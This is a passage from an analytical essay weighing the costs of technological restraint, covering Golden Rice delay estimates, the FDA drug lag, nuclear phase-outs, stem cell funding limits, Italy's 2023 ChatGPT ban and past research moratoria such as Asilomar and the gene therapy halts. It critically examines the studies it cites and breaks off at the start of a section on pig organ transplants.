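The best-known academic estimate is in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, by the agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman (2014). They asked how large the Indian government must have thought the drawbacks of Golden Rice were, given that it had not approved the crop.

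India was losing about 2.3 million DALYs a year to vitamin A deficiency, including those from about 71,600 child deaths. They used a pessimistic scenario in which Golden Rice would save about 204,000 DALYs a year, 9 percent of the total. They valued each DALY at a modest $500 and discounted future benefits by 3 percent a year. A publicity campaign and continued breeding would cost only about $20 million, so the net benefit of introducing the rice in 2002 came to $2.76 billion.

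A government that looked only at these figures would have approved the rice at once. Wesseler and Zilberman therefore infer that the government also saw another cost, which they call a perceived cost. This might be a fear of environmental damage or of losing an election. They treat this cost as irreversible and assume that the government expects to learn in about ten years whether it is real, with a 50 percent chance that it is not.

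The government then has two choices:

- **Approve now.** It gains $2.76 billion but bears the perceived cost.
- **Wait.** It introduces the rice later, and only if the cost turns out to be imaginary. The 50 percent chance halves the expected benefit, and discounting for the wait reduces it further, to $1.07 billion.

Waiting is the better choice only if the perceived cost exceeds the difference between these two sums, about US$1.70 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $199 million a year. In a more optimistic scenario, where the rice does more good, the figure is $1.36 billion a year.

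The $199 million is the smallest perceived cost that would make the delay rational, if the government reasoned as the model assumes and the rice was ready in 2002. Nobody paid or observed this amount. Wesseler and Zilberman call it an indicator of the opposition's power, but the model attributes any delay to perceived costs, so it would give the same number if breeders had not finished their work.

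The estimated loss of life is ten years of delay multiplied by 204,000 DALYs a year, or about 2.04 million DALYs, which discounting reduces to the 1.4 million "life years" in the paper's summary. This calculation does not depend on the option model, but it depends heavily on the start date. If the rice would not have been ready until 2010, the undiscounted loss by 2012 falls to about 400,000 DALYs.

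Wesseler and Zilberman also conclude that opponents do best to raise new doubts just before a decision, because the sooner a government expects to learn the truth, the more it gains by waiting. This follows from their model whether or not the doubts are sound.

### Olvera's estimate for eleven countries

A more recent estimate, *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (Olvera, 2026), gives deaths directly. It attributes the deaths of about 106,000 children (range 71,000 to 141,000) in eleven countries between 2006 and 2024 to a campaign led by Greenpeace. India accounts for 79,000 of these deaths and Indonesia for 10,500. Olvera published the full program, so anyone can change the assumptions and rerun it.

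For each country and year, Olvera starts with all deaths of children under five and works out the share due to vitamin A deficiency, assuming that a deficient child is 75 percent more likely to die than other children. The next step removes the children whom supplements already protect. The last step multiplies what remains by the share of children eating Golden Rice and by a measure of how much that rice helps them. The main assumptions are:

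- GR2E was ready by 2005, and countries would have introduced it between 2006 and 2013. India would have done so in 2009.
- Adoption would have taken eight years to reach half of its ceiling, which is 70 percent of the rice grown in each country.
- The rice contains 6.3 µg of beta-carotene per gram, and the body converts it at Tang's ratio of 3.8 to 1.
- Vitamin A reduces child deaths by 18 percent, halfway between the two readings of the capsule trials. The published range uses 12 and 24 percent.

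Olvera chose some of these assumptions carefully. After losses in storage, Olvera's rice contains about 4.1 µg per gram, which fits what Zagado and colleagues found in Philippine rice after two months. Longer storage would lower the estimate, though. Olvera cites a study in which Golden Rice kept only 13 percent of its beta-carotene after ten weeks, and using that figure in the formula instead of 65 percent would cut the total to about 40,000 deaths. Using WHO's ratio of 12 to 1 would halve the total. If farmers everywhere grew rice as rich in beta-carotene as the Bangladeshi lines, the total would rise by about a quarter.

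The published range varies only the effect of vitamin A on deaths. Changing the launch date, the adoption ceiling and the mortality effect for India, one after another, moves the result much further:

| Assumptions for India | Deaths up to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Olvera's: launch in 2009, 70% ceiling, 18% fewer deaths | 79,000 |
| Launch in 2014 instead | 27,000 |
| Launch in 2014 and a 35% ceiling | 14,000 |
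| Launch in 2014, a 35% ceiling and 12% fewer deaths | 9,000 |
| The same, but with DEVTA's 4% | 3,000 |

The launch date makes the largest difference. A new seed spreads slowly at first, and the count stops in 2024, so a launch in 2014 leaves little time for the rice to reach most fields. Child deaths in India were also falling quickly. None of these changes is extreme. IRRI first field-tested the GR2E breeding lines in 2015, and launching in 2017 would by itself reduce the Indian figure to about 10,000.

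Olvera's count of deaths from vitamin A deficiency also looks too high. The formula gives about 173,000 in India in 2010, even after removing the children whom supplements protect. Wesseler and Zilberman used 71,600 for India, and *Biofortified β-carotene rice improves vitamin A intake* cites an estimate of 157,000 for the whole world. One likely reason is that Olvera applies the extra risk to every death under five, including the many that happen in the first weeks of life, before a baby eats any rice. If the true number of deaths is less than half of what the formula gives, the central estimate of lives lost should also fall by more than half.

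### Activists, regulators or breeders?

Both estimates assume that the rice was ready and that opposition kept it from farmers. Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that activists were not the main reason for the delay, because IRRI's breeders had not yet produced a Golden Rice that grew as well as the varieties farmers already planted.

The breeding record supports them on several points. The 2002 version had too little beta-carotene to make much difference. IRRI's earlier lines of the improved rice yielded less than ordinary rice, and breeders had to start again with GR2E, which carries the new genes at a different place in the genome. In field tests in 2015 and 2016, Swamy and colleagues found that the GR2E lines mostly matched their parent varieties. Farmers probably could not have adopted a competitive Golden Rice in 2002 or 2006 unless the earlier breeding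 had gone much faster.

Wesseler and Zilberman reply in *Golden Rice* (2016) that the work would have gone faster under different rules. They took the 2002 date from the expectations of experienced breeders and genetic engineers. Regulators approve each insertion of new genes, or "event", separately, which makes testing many events very expensive. Developers therefore choose one and cross it into each local variety in turn. With lighter rules, they could have inserted the genes into many varieties at once and kept those that grew well. A bad choice of event would then have caused a much shorter delay.

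This is a good reply to the claim that the delay was purely technical. It does not justify the 2002 date, because lighter rules would not have raised the beta-carotene content of the first version. It also changes who is responsible, because the rules covered all GM crops and governments adopted them for many reasons, of which pressure from Greenpeace was only one. A reasonable reading is that breeding problems explain much of the delay before 2015, regulation made those problems worse, and organised opposition explains more of the delay afterwards.

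Greenpeace tried to stop Golden Rice. It called the rice a "techno-fix" whose true purpose was to make people accept GM food (quoted in Nestle 2013), and in 2012 it said the rice could make malnutrition worse. Activists attacked at least one test field in the Philippines. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter condemning Greenpeace's campaign.

Greenpeace's more serious argument is that cheaper remedies already exist. Nestle, a nutritionist, adds that foods rich in beta-carotene are plentiful in many affected countries, but that parents often think these foods are unsuitable for young children. Vitamin A supplements have done a great deal of good, but they reached only 59 percent of the children meant to get them in 2022, according to Science-Based Medicine. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that Golden Rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives reached everyone. They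 chose India for their study partly because they expected vitamin A deficiency to last longer there.

### Kurzweil's claim about Africa

Kurzweil later made a stronger claim than he had in 2005. While promoting the documentary *Transcendent Man*, he said that "hundreds of thousands of kids went blind in Africa" because of opposition to Golden Rice, according to Gizmodo's *The Nature Of Humanity Is To Change Nature*.

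Even Olvera's figures do not support Kurzweil's claim. The estimate includes only two African countries, Nigeria and Tanzania, where rice is a secondary food. They account for about 3,900 of the deaths up to 2024. Olvera assumes that two to four children go blind for every one who dies, which gives 8,000 to 16,000 blinded children in the two countries. Kurzweil's number is more than ten times as high. It is closer to Olvera's total of 210,000 to 425,000 blinded children across all eleven countries, but nearly all of those children are in Asia.

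That total is doubtful. WHO's widely quoted figures are that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind each year and about half of them die within a year. That is about two blinded children for each death, counting only deaths among blinded children. Many other children die of measles or diarrhoea without losing their sight, so multiplying all the deaths by two to four probably overstates the number who went blind.

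### The Philippines and Bangladesh

Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States have judged Golden Rice as safe as ordinary rice. The Philippines approved it as food in December 2019 and for commercial planting in July 2021, the first country to do so. Farmers planted 38 hectares in the wet season of 2022 and 117 hectares a year later. Zagado and colleagues report that 97 percent of the households surveyed would include the rice in their diet. But only 1,305 households had received any, and the government planned to reach a million by 2030.

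On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals in Manila revoked the planting permit, after a challenge by 14 opponents including Greenpeace. The court said that conflicting scientific views created "potentially severe and grave threats" to people and the environment, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. It barred commercial planting until government agencies submitted proof of safety, which is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle. The reasons TRT World quotes concern only the risks of growing the rice, though about two million Philippine children under five lack vitamin A.

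The ruling still prevented commercial planting in 2026. In May, Zagado and colleagues wrote that the rice would enter the normal seed system once it was clear of legal cases, and Olvera lists an appeal to the Supreme Court as pending. In June, Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* referred to Supreme Court rulings that had exposed flaws in the biosafety rules, but did not report a final decision on the permit. It also reported that regulators had approved another GM rice from the same institutes, enriched with iron and zinc. MASIPAG, a farmers' network, wants that approval suspended too.

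In Bangladesh, an application to grow Golden Rice has been pending since 2017. Breeders there put the trait into BRRI dhan29, which covers about 26 percent of the country's irrigated dry-season rice land, according to *Development and Field Evaluation of Near-Isogenic Lines of GR2-EBRRI dhan29 Golden Rice* (Biswas, Swamy and colleagues, 2021). Golden Rice could therefore have spread fairly quickly once approved.

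A court in the Philippines and a regulator in Bangladesh have clearly held up a finished crop, so the years lost are much easier to establish there than in India. But Golden Rice would also prevent far fewer deaths in those two countries. If all domestically grown rice were Golden Rice, Olvera's formula gives about 130 deaths prevented each year in the Philippines and 270 in Bangladesh, compared with 10,400 in India. Wesseler and Zilberman say India is not considering the technology because of heavy domestic opposition. The largest part of every estimate therefore depends on a guess about when India would have approved the rice, and how many farmers would have planted it, if nobody had objected.

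## Comparisons that measure what restraint cost

In a natural experiment, a rule or event affects some places or groups and not others. This requires less guesswork than the estimates for Golden Rice, because the unaffected group shows roughly what would have happened anyway. Researchers often analyse natural experiments using difference-in-differences, which means subtracting the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group over the same period. If a country bans a tool and its output falls by 10 percent, while output in a neighbouring country falls by 4 percent, researchers attribute 6 percentage points of the fall to the ban. This assumes that, without the ban, output would have changed by the same percentage in both countries.

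### The drug lag

Until 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the FDA decided within 180 days that the company had not shown it to be safe. Amendments that year also required proof that the drug worked, removed the deadline and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

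In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much of this drop the amendments caused. He fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments. But it was fitted to only 15 years of data, and it could have missed another cause, such as chemists running out of easy discoveries.

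Britain is a useful comparison because its companies were drawing on the same science. Peltzman used figures from William Wardell, a pharmacologist whose work made the American "drug lag" well known. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971, a fall of 54 percent relative to Britain. Peltzman's model gives a fall of 66 percent for the later period. He thinks the British comparison understates the effect, since British firms also sold drugs in America and might abandon a drug that could not repay the cost of American trials.

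To value the missing drugs rather than just count them, Peltzman estimated how much more buyers would have been willing to pay for them than they would have had to pay. After subtracting the money the amendments saved people from wasting on useless drugs, he put the net loss at $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

The subtraction is the weakest part of the calculation. Drugs introduced shortly before the amendments kept their market share for four years, and Peltzman inferred that few of them were useless, because doctors would have stopped prescribing a drug that did not work. But patients often recover without treatment, and their doctors may credit the drug, which is why controlled trials are needed. Peltzman also checked his result against the judgements of hospitals and expert panels, and says they did not change his conclusion.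 He measured the loss in dollars, and it can't be converted into a number of deaths.

### A million deaths from heart disease

Kurzweil wrote that each year of delay in heart disease treatments results in a million American deaths. According to US death records, about 650,000 people died of heart disease in 2005, when his book came out. The total for all cardiovascular diseases, including stroke, was about 860,000. So even a perfect cure that reached every patient immediately could not have saved a million people a year.

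A more realistic treatment might prevent a quarter of heart disease deaths. In that case, a one-year delay would lead to about 160,000 deaths, which is still an enormous loss. Like Kurzweil's figure, this estimate assumes that the treatment works as well as supposed and that regulation or opposition, rather than unfinished research, delays it by a full year.

### Thalidomide

Any account of the harm done by drug regulation also has to include the harm it prevents, as it did with thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. By the usual estimate, the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, about half of them in West Germany. The United States had very few cases because the FDA kept it off the market, and Americans received it only from doctors who were testing it.

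Thalidomide helped to get the 1962 amendments passed, but Peltzman points out that the FDA had kept the drug off the US market under the older law. The episode therefore supports checking drugs before sale but doesn't show that the new requirements were needed. A magazine article from the Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that favours less regulation, adds that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide, and had not rejected it, when the harm came to light, and that it would probably have approved the drug. The article quotes two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 rules would not have stopped it.

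If they are right, the delay itself protected Americans. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the company for more evidence on thalidomide, and meanwhile doctors abroad noticed the birth defects. Waiting had option value, but Americans learned of the danger because people in other countries had taken the drug first. If every regulator had waited for the others, the danger would have had to show up in trials, and at that time it might easily not have.

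Peltzman left drug safety to a separate, longer study, so his estimate does not include any later disasters that the amendments prevented. Including them would have been hard, because a disaster on the scale of thalidomide might happen once in several decades and he had only eight years of data under the new rules.

### How strict approval should be

A regulator can make the mistake of approving a drug that doesn't work or of rejecting one that does. The usual standard limits the chance that a useless drug will pass its trial by luck to 2.5 percent, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what the limit should be if it depended on how much harm each mistake does. Their limit was 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly,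 it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, stricter than the current rule. In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) gave 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 percent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

To get these figures, they estimated the harm from each mistake using data on the burden of each disease. They then looked for the trial size and threshold that would do the least harm on average, counting both the volunteers who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial and the patients affected afterwards. They also assumed that every ineffective drug has side effects.

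In an invented example of the trade-off, companies test 400 drugs, half of which work, in trials that would detect 80 percent of the effective ones at the usual threshold. Trial size is the same in every row.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Effective drugs approved (of 200) | Useless drugs approved (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 137 | 2 |
| 2.5% | 160 | 5 |
| 25% | 197 | 50 |

Relaxing the threshold from 2.5 to 25 percent gives patients 37 more effective drugs and 45 more useless ones. That may be worthwhile for people who will soon die without treatment. Tightening it to 1 percent keeps out only three more useless drugs but also 23 effective ones, which makes sense only if approving a useless drug does about eight times as much harm as rejecting an effective one.

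The answer also depends on what share of the tested drugs work. If only one in ten did, the relaxed threshold would let through 81 more useless drugs and seven more effective ones. The relaxed threshold might itself lower that share by encouraging companies to submit weaker candidates. Medicines designed with AI have to pass the same trials, so the thresholds will matter for them too.

In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. FDA guidance generally does not bind companies, and this draft does not abandon the usual standard. The blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) expresses disappointment that the draft's first proposed approach is to calibrate a trial to the conventional error rate.

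*Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper on what FDA rules cost, finds that speeding up approval of the Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This is good evidence that speed can be very valuable in an emergency, but the case was unusual. Infections were so common that large trials could show within months whether the vaccines worked, while a trial for a slow disease may take years. Loosening rules can also reduce the supply of new medicines. The same paper finds that making it easier to sell generic copies of existing drugs lowered prices but discouraged innovation, though the benefits to consumers were larger.

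### Closing nuclear power stations

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear plants within 14 months. Imported fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019).

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied whether the higher prices caused deaths by making people use less heating. They compared how deaths varied with temperature and electricity prices in Japan's 21 largest cities, and found that very cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. A Cato Institute summary of the study (2020) puts the extra deaths at 1,280 or more from 2011 to 2014. These cities contain 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national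 total would be about 4,600 if everyone else responded the same way.

People who cannot afford heating are plausibly more likely to die in the cold, but the size of the effect is less certain. The government and power companies also urged people to save electricity after the accident, so some households may have turned down the heating for reasons other than price.

The 2019 version says that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident itself, and its summary compares the 1,280 deaths with a projected 130 from radiation. That projection leaves out deaths from the evacuation. Officials in Fukushima prefecture attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, many of them among old people who had to leave hospitals and care homes. The shutdown also could not undo the accident, so the deaths it caused should be weighed against those from future accidents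 it might have prevented. The summary of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), drops the comparison with the accident and describes the results as evidence of a health benefit from nuclear power.

In 2011, Germany closed almost half of its nuclear plants and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the effects using hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model. They found that coal plants and imported electricity mainly replaced the lost nuclear power. Pollution from burning coal shortens lives.

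The estimated cost has fallen. The early version by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) put it at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes that version's figure of 1,100 deaths a year. The published paper (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, compared with roughly €11 billion for the early estimate at the exchange rate of the time. If the estimate of deaths fell in proportion, it would be about 300 to 800 a year. Most of the cost is the value placed on lives, nearly $8 million per death in the early version, so readers who value a life differently will get a different total.

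Jarvis and colleagues also weigh the disaster that the phase-out was meant to prevent, and conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the policy worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined 15,000 years or so, with three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one such accident per 5,000 years of operation, or a 0.2 percent chance each year for a group of ten reactors. At that rate, closing ten reactors at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year would be worthwhile only if an accident caused €1.5 trillion to €4 trillion of damage.

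A critic could argue that old reactors are more dangerous than average, or that the safety record is too short to include the worst possible accident. But reactors have run for a combined 15,000 years, and there is no comparable record for engineered viruses or superintelligent AI.

### Limits on stem cell research

The effect of restricting research is harder to assess, because the benefits of the research may be decades away. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured how one restriction affected the research itself. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on them to cell lines that already existed, though private funders could still pay for work on new ones.

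Furman and colleagues counted how often later papers by American and foreign scientists cited 16 important papers on these cells. For comparison, they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a technique for silencing genes. Both fields had made breakthroughs in the United States in 1998, but the new policy did not affect RNA interference research. If American science had been falling behind for some general reason, American work in that field should have declined too.

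Compared with work abroad, American follow-up research on embryonic stem cells was about 59 percent below its expected level in 2002 and 2003. It was 29 percent below from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. Research at the top 25 universities recovered almost completely, partly because scientists there could raise private money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it from donors by 2006. Research elsewhere in the country recovered less. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 but not afterwards.

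When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem cell research with other stem cell research instead of RNA interference, they found a clear American decline only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust that comparison because scientists who lost funding for embryonic cells could easily switch to adult or animal cells, which would make the two fields move together. But if scientists did switch, some of the lost effort went into other useful research.

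Citations are also a poor guide to entirely new approaches, such as the method Japanese scientists announced in 2006 for turning ordinary adult cells into cells very like embryonic ones. They don't show whether any patient had to wait longer for a treatment, either. A discovery made in Israel or Britain could help Americans too, so the loss to patients was probably smaller than the loss to American laboratories.

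It is also debatable whether the policy was a restriction at all. It allowed the first federal money for this research, and Furman and colleagues call it restrictive because scientists had expected more. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an essay in The Scientist, describes an argument that the policy increased total funding by prompting states, companies and charities to step in. They did, but figures from 2002 and 2003 suggest they took several years to make up for the lost federal support.

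### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The clearest natural experiment on AI comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was inaccessible from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Italy's data protection authority had objected to how OpenAI collected and used personal data, and access returned when OpenAI complied with its demands (*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024)). Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, and GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, recorded their activity and that of programmers in Italy.

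Studies of these records disagree even about whether the ban reduced output:

| Study | Comparison countries | Period | Main result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky 2023 | Austria, France | Days around the ban | About 50% fewer software releases for two working days, then recovery |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | Less experienced programmers about 10% more likely to be active for two days |
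| Bonabi and colleagues 2025 | France, Portugal | Four months | Output 6.4% lower during the ban |

The first result is the most dramatic but the least reliable. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found the drop only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Releases are rare, and broader measures of the same programmers' work showed no significant change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper and studied more than 36,000 users. It found that without ChatGPT, experienced programmers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs, while beginners produced more and better code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

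*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. The study found that beginners gained the most productivity from access to ChatGPT, which contradicts the 2024 paper, and that programmers took up new programming languages 8.4 percent less during the ban. Its longer period is better suited to software projects, which take weeks, but it measured the number of contributions, not how useful the code was.

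Financial analysts' work seems to have suffered too. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate.

All these figures probably understate what a complete loss of access would do. After the ban, Italians searched Google more often for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, remained available. If half of ChatGPT's users got round the ban, a measured fall of 6.4 percent would mean a fall of nearly 13 percent among those who did not. Bonabi and colleagues argue, though, that workarounds made little difference to their results.

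Many people may get around a longer ban. OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in several countries, including China and Russia. In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy trained a program to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, partly by words it uses often, such as "delve". They estimate that by August 2023 scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6 percent of new preprints (papers posted before journal review), and that use was 7.7 percent higher in the blocked countries. Scientists there may have needed more help with English, but their use was also higher than in other Asian countries where English is not an official language.

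These results support Kurzweil's claim that people evade bans, but only for bans on using a service that is still running abroad. An Italian programmer can use a VPN to reach a computer in America, but this only helps if a company has already trained the model. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how well governments could enforce an agreed limit on training.

They also leave out what Italy gained. OpenAI responded to the authority's privacy concerns within a month, so a short restriction won some concessions and seems to have done modest harm. A similar ban would probably do more damage today, because ChatGPT was less than five months old when the ban began, and people now rely on much more capable systems for much more of their work.

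Researchers have begun similar comparisons for the European Union's AI Act, using data on new companies, patents and medical device approvals. So far the results conflict. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT set off an investment boom centred on the United States, so the law's effect is hard to separate from the boom's.

### Why rare disasters do not show up

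Cold deaths, coal pollution, missing drugs and missing code are all common enough for researchers to count within a few years, but a catastrophe that restraint prevents may not appear in the data. Suppose a rule removes a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an accident that would kill ten million people. The rule saves 10,000 lives a year on average. But there is a 99 percent chance that the accident would not have happened in ten years even without the rule, so a study comparing countries with and without it over that period would almost certainly find its harms and no benefit.

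More data reduces the uncertainty only slowly. Even 20 years of using a technology without a disaster cannot rule out an annual risk as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

Even after a global catastrophe, comparing countries would not measure the benefit of restraint. Difference-in-differences works only if the comparison group escapes the effect being measured. If a country with lax rules released an engineered plague, the plague would also kill people in countries with strict rules, and the difference in death rates might be close to zero. The strict rules would then seem to have achieved nothing, even though they would have prevented the plague if every country had adopted them.

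The method can miss rare benefits too. Peltzman could count the drugs that never appeared, but could not tell whether one of them would have been as important as penicillin. The study of stem cells could not show whether a missing experiment would have led to a cure. These comparisons are therefore most useful for restraint whose harms and benefits are both frequent, such as routine drug regulation, and least useful for the technologies Joy feared most, where a single event could outweigh everything the comparisons measure.

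## The record of past moratoria and early warnings

Scientists and governments have paused risky biological research several times. These pauses show whether people obey them, how long they last, and sometimes whether the danger was real.

| What stopped | Who stopped it | How long | Feared hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Molecular biologists worldwide, voluntarily | July 1974 to February 1975 | New disease germs, cancer |
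| Trials of transplants from pigs | National regulators | Months in the US from 1997; 2004 to 2009 in Australia | Pig viruses spreading among people |
| One type of gene therapy | The FDA, with similar halts in Europe | January to April 2003 in the US | Leukaemia in patients |
| Work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The US government, for research it funded | October 2014 to December 2017 | A pandemic |
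| Similar work on a wider range of germs | The US government, for research it funded | From May 2025 | A pandemic |
| Work towards mirror-image bacteria | Scientists, voluntarily | From December 2024 | Germs that immune systems cannot recognise |

### Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing much easier.

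In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The committee asked only for careful thought before experiments with other animal DNA.

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume work under safeguards. The riskier experiments would need secure laboratories and weakened microbes that could not survive outside them. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, who had signed the call for a halt and now wanted it to end without such detailed restrictions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules based on the Asilomar principles in June 1976, according to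 Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Fredrickson says that nobody relaxed the restrictions much until the end of 1978, so they lasted far longer than the halt.

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that biologists had strictly followed the Asilomar guidelines, which is nearly right. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, reports no known violations of the voluntary halt and two violations of the later rules. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene in a carrier that NIH had approved but not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier that was less safe than the first. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. He resigned as head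 of his department and lost several grants.

This good record covers only scientists who worked in the open. When a Soviet delegate said at the end of the conference that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community, his government was expanding its secret germ-weapons programme.

The halt probably delayed medicine very little. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists expected drugs soon, but that manipulating genes for useful purposes proved unexpectedly hard. Human insulin made by bacteria reached patients in 1982. Even if the halt delayed it by seven months, most people with diabetes could already get insulin from pigs and cattle.

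The danger also seems to have been small. Berg says that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Fredrickson objects to judging the conference by what people learned afterwards. His objection is reasonable, because in 1975 the experiments that could have settled the question were the ones suspected of being dangerous, and waiting a few months did little harm.

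Berg doubts that the Asilomar approach would work for disputes about embryos or GM crops. At Asilomar, the researchers raised the concerns themselves before an organised opposition had formed, and they all wanted the work to continue. People who think an experiment is wrong in principle have no reason to agree on how to do it safely.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy puts a working gene into a patient's cells, often using a modified virus. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disease, received such a virus in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. His immune system reacted violently to it, and he died four days later. The FDA found that the researchers had failed to disclose alarming side effects in earlier patients and the deaths of monkeys given the same virus, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The university suspended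 its research, and regulators tightened their oversight.

In Europe, five of 20 children given gene therapy for a severe inherited immune deficiency later developed leukaemia, and one died, according to Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*. The virus used to deliver the therapeutic gene had inserted it next to a gene that can cause cancer. In January 2003 the FDA stopped all American trials that used this type of virus in blood stem cells, and eased the ban in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*.

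The official halt lasted about three months, but a gene therapy researcher told Science News that the field entered "a five-to-10-year dark age". No regulator ordered a halt of that length. Many research teams left gene therapy, and those that stayed had to build better viruses. *20 Years of Legislation*, a review of Australian regulation, dates the safer viruses from 2007. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012. The United States approved Luxturna, which treats an inherited form of blindness, in late 2017, according to PLOS (2019).

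Kurzweil cited gene therapy as a case of excessive caution. He complained that millions of people who needed it carried little political weight against "a handful of well-publicized casualties". He was right that some patients should have been free to accept the risk. One of 20 treated children died, which is terrible, but a child with the same disease and no suitable bone marrow donor might well have died without treatment.

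Still, much of the delay came from the viruses themselves, which would have harmed more people if trials had continued. Stricter checks in 1999 might even have saved time. If the FDA had known about the monkeys and the earlier patients, it could have stopped the trial before Gelsinger joined it, and the field might have avoided the scandal.

Recent deaths have not caused a similar collapse. In March 2025 a 16-year-old boy died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, and PharmaVoice compared the case with Gelsinger's. In July, after a second teenager died, the FDA asked the manufacturer to stop all shipments. Within about ten days it allowed treatment to resume for patients who could still walk, because both boys who died had lost that ability. Secrecy also remains a problem. In *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates*, Haseltine reports two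 undisclosed deaths from gene editing.

Money is now a large obstacle too. *Gene therapy genie back in the bottle?* (Landenberger, 2025) reports that treatments cost millions, fewer patients are coming forward than companies would like, and some companies have left the field. Faster approval alone would not bring these treatments to people who cannot pay for them.

### Organs from pigs

Far more people need a new kidney or heart than donors can supply, and pigs have organs of about the right size. But pigs carry viruses in their DNA, and in 1997 researchers showed that some of these could infect human cells in a dish. Transplant patients take drugs that weaken their immune systems, so a pig virus might adapt to humans in one patient and spread to people who had never agreed to the risk.

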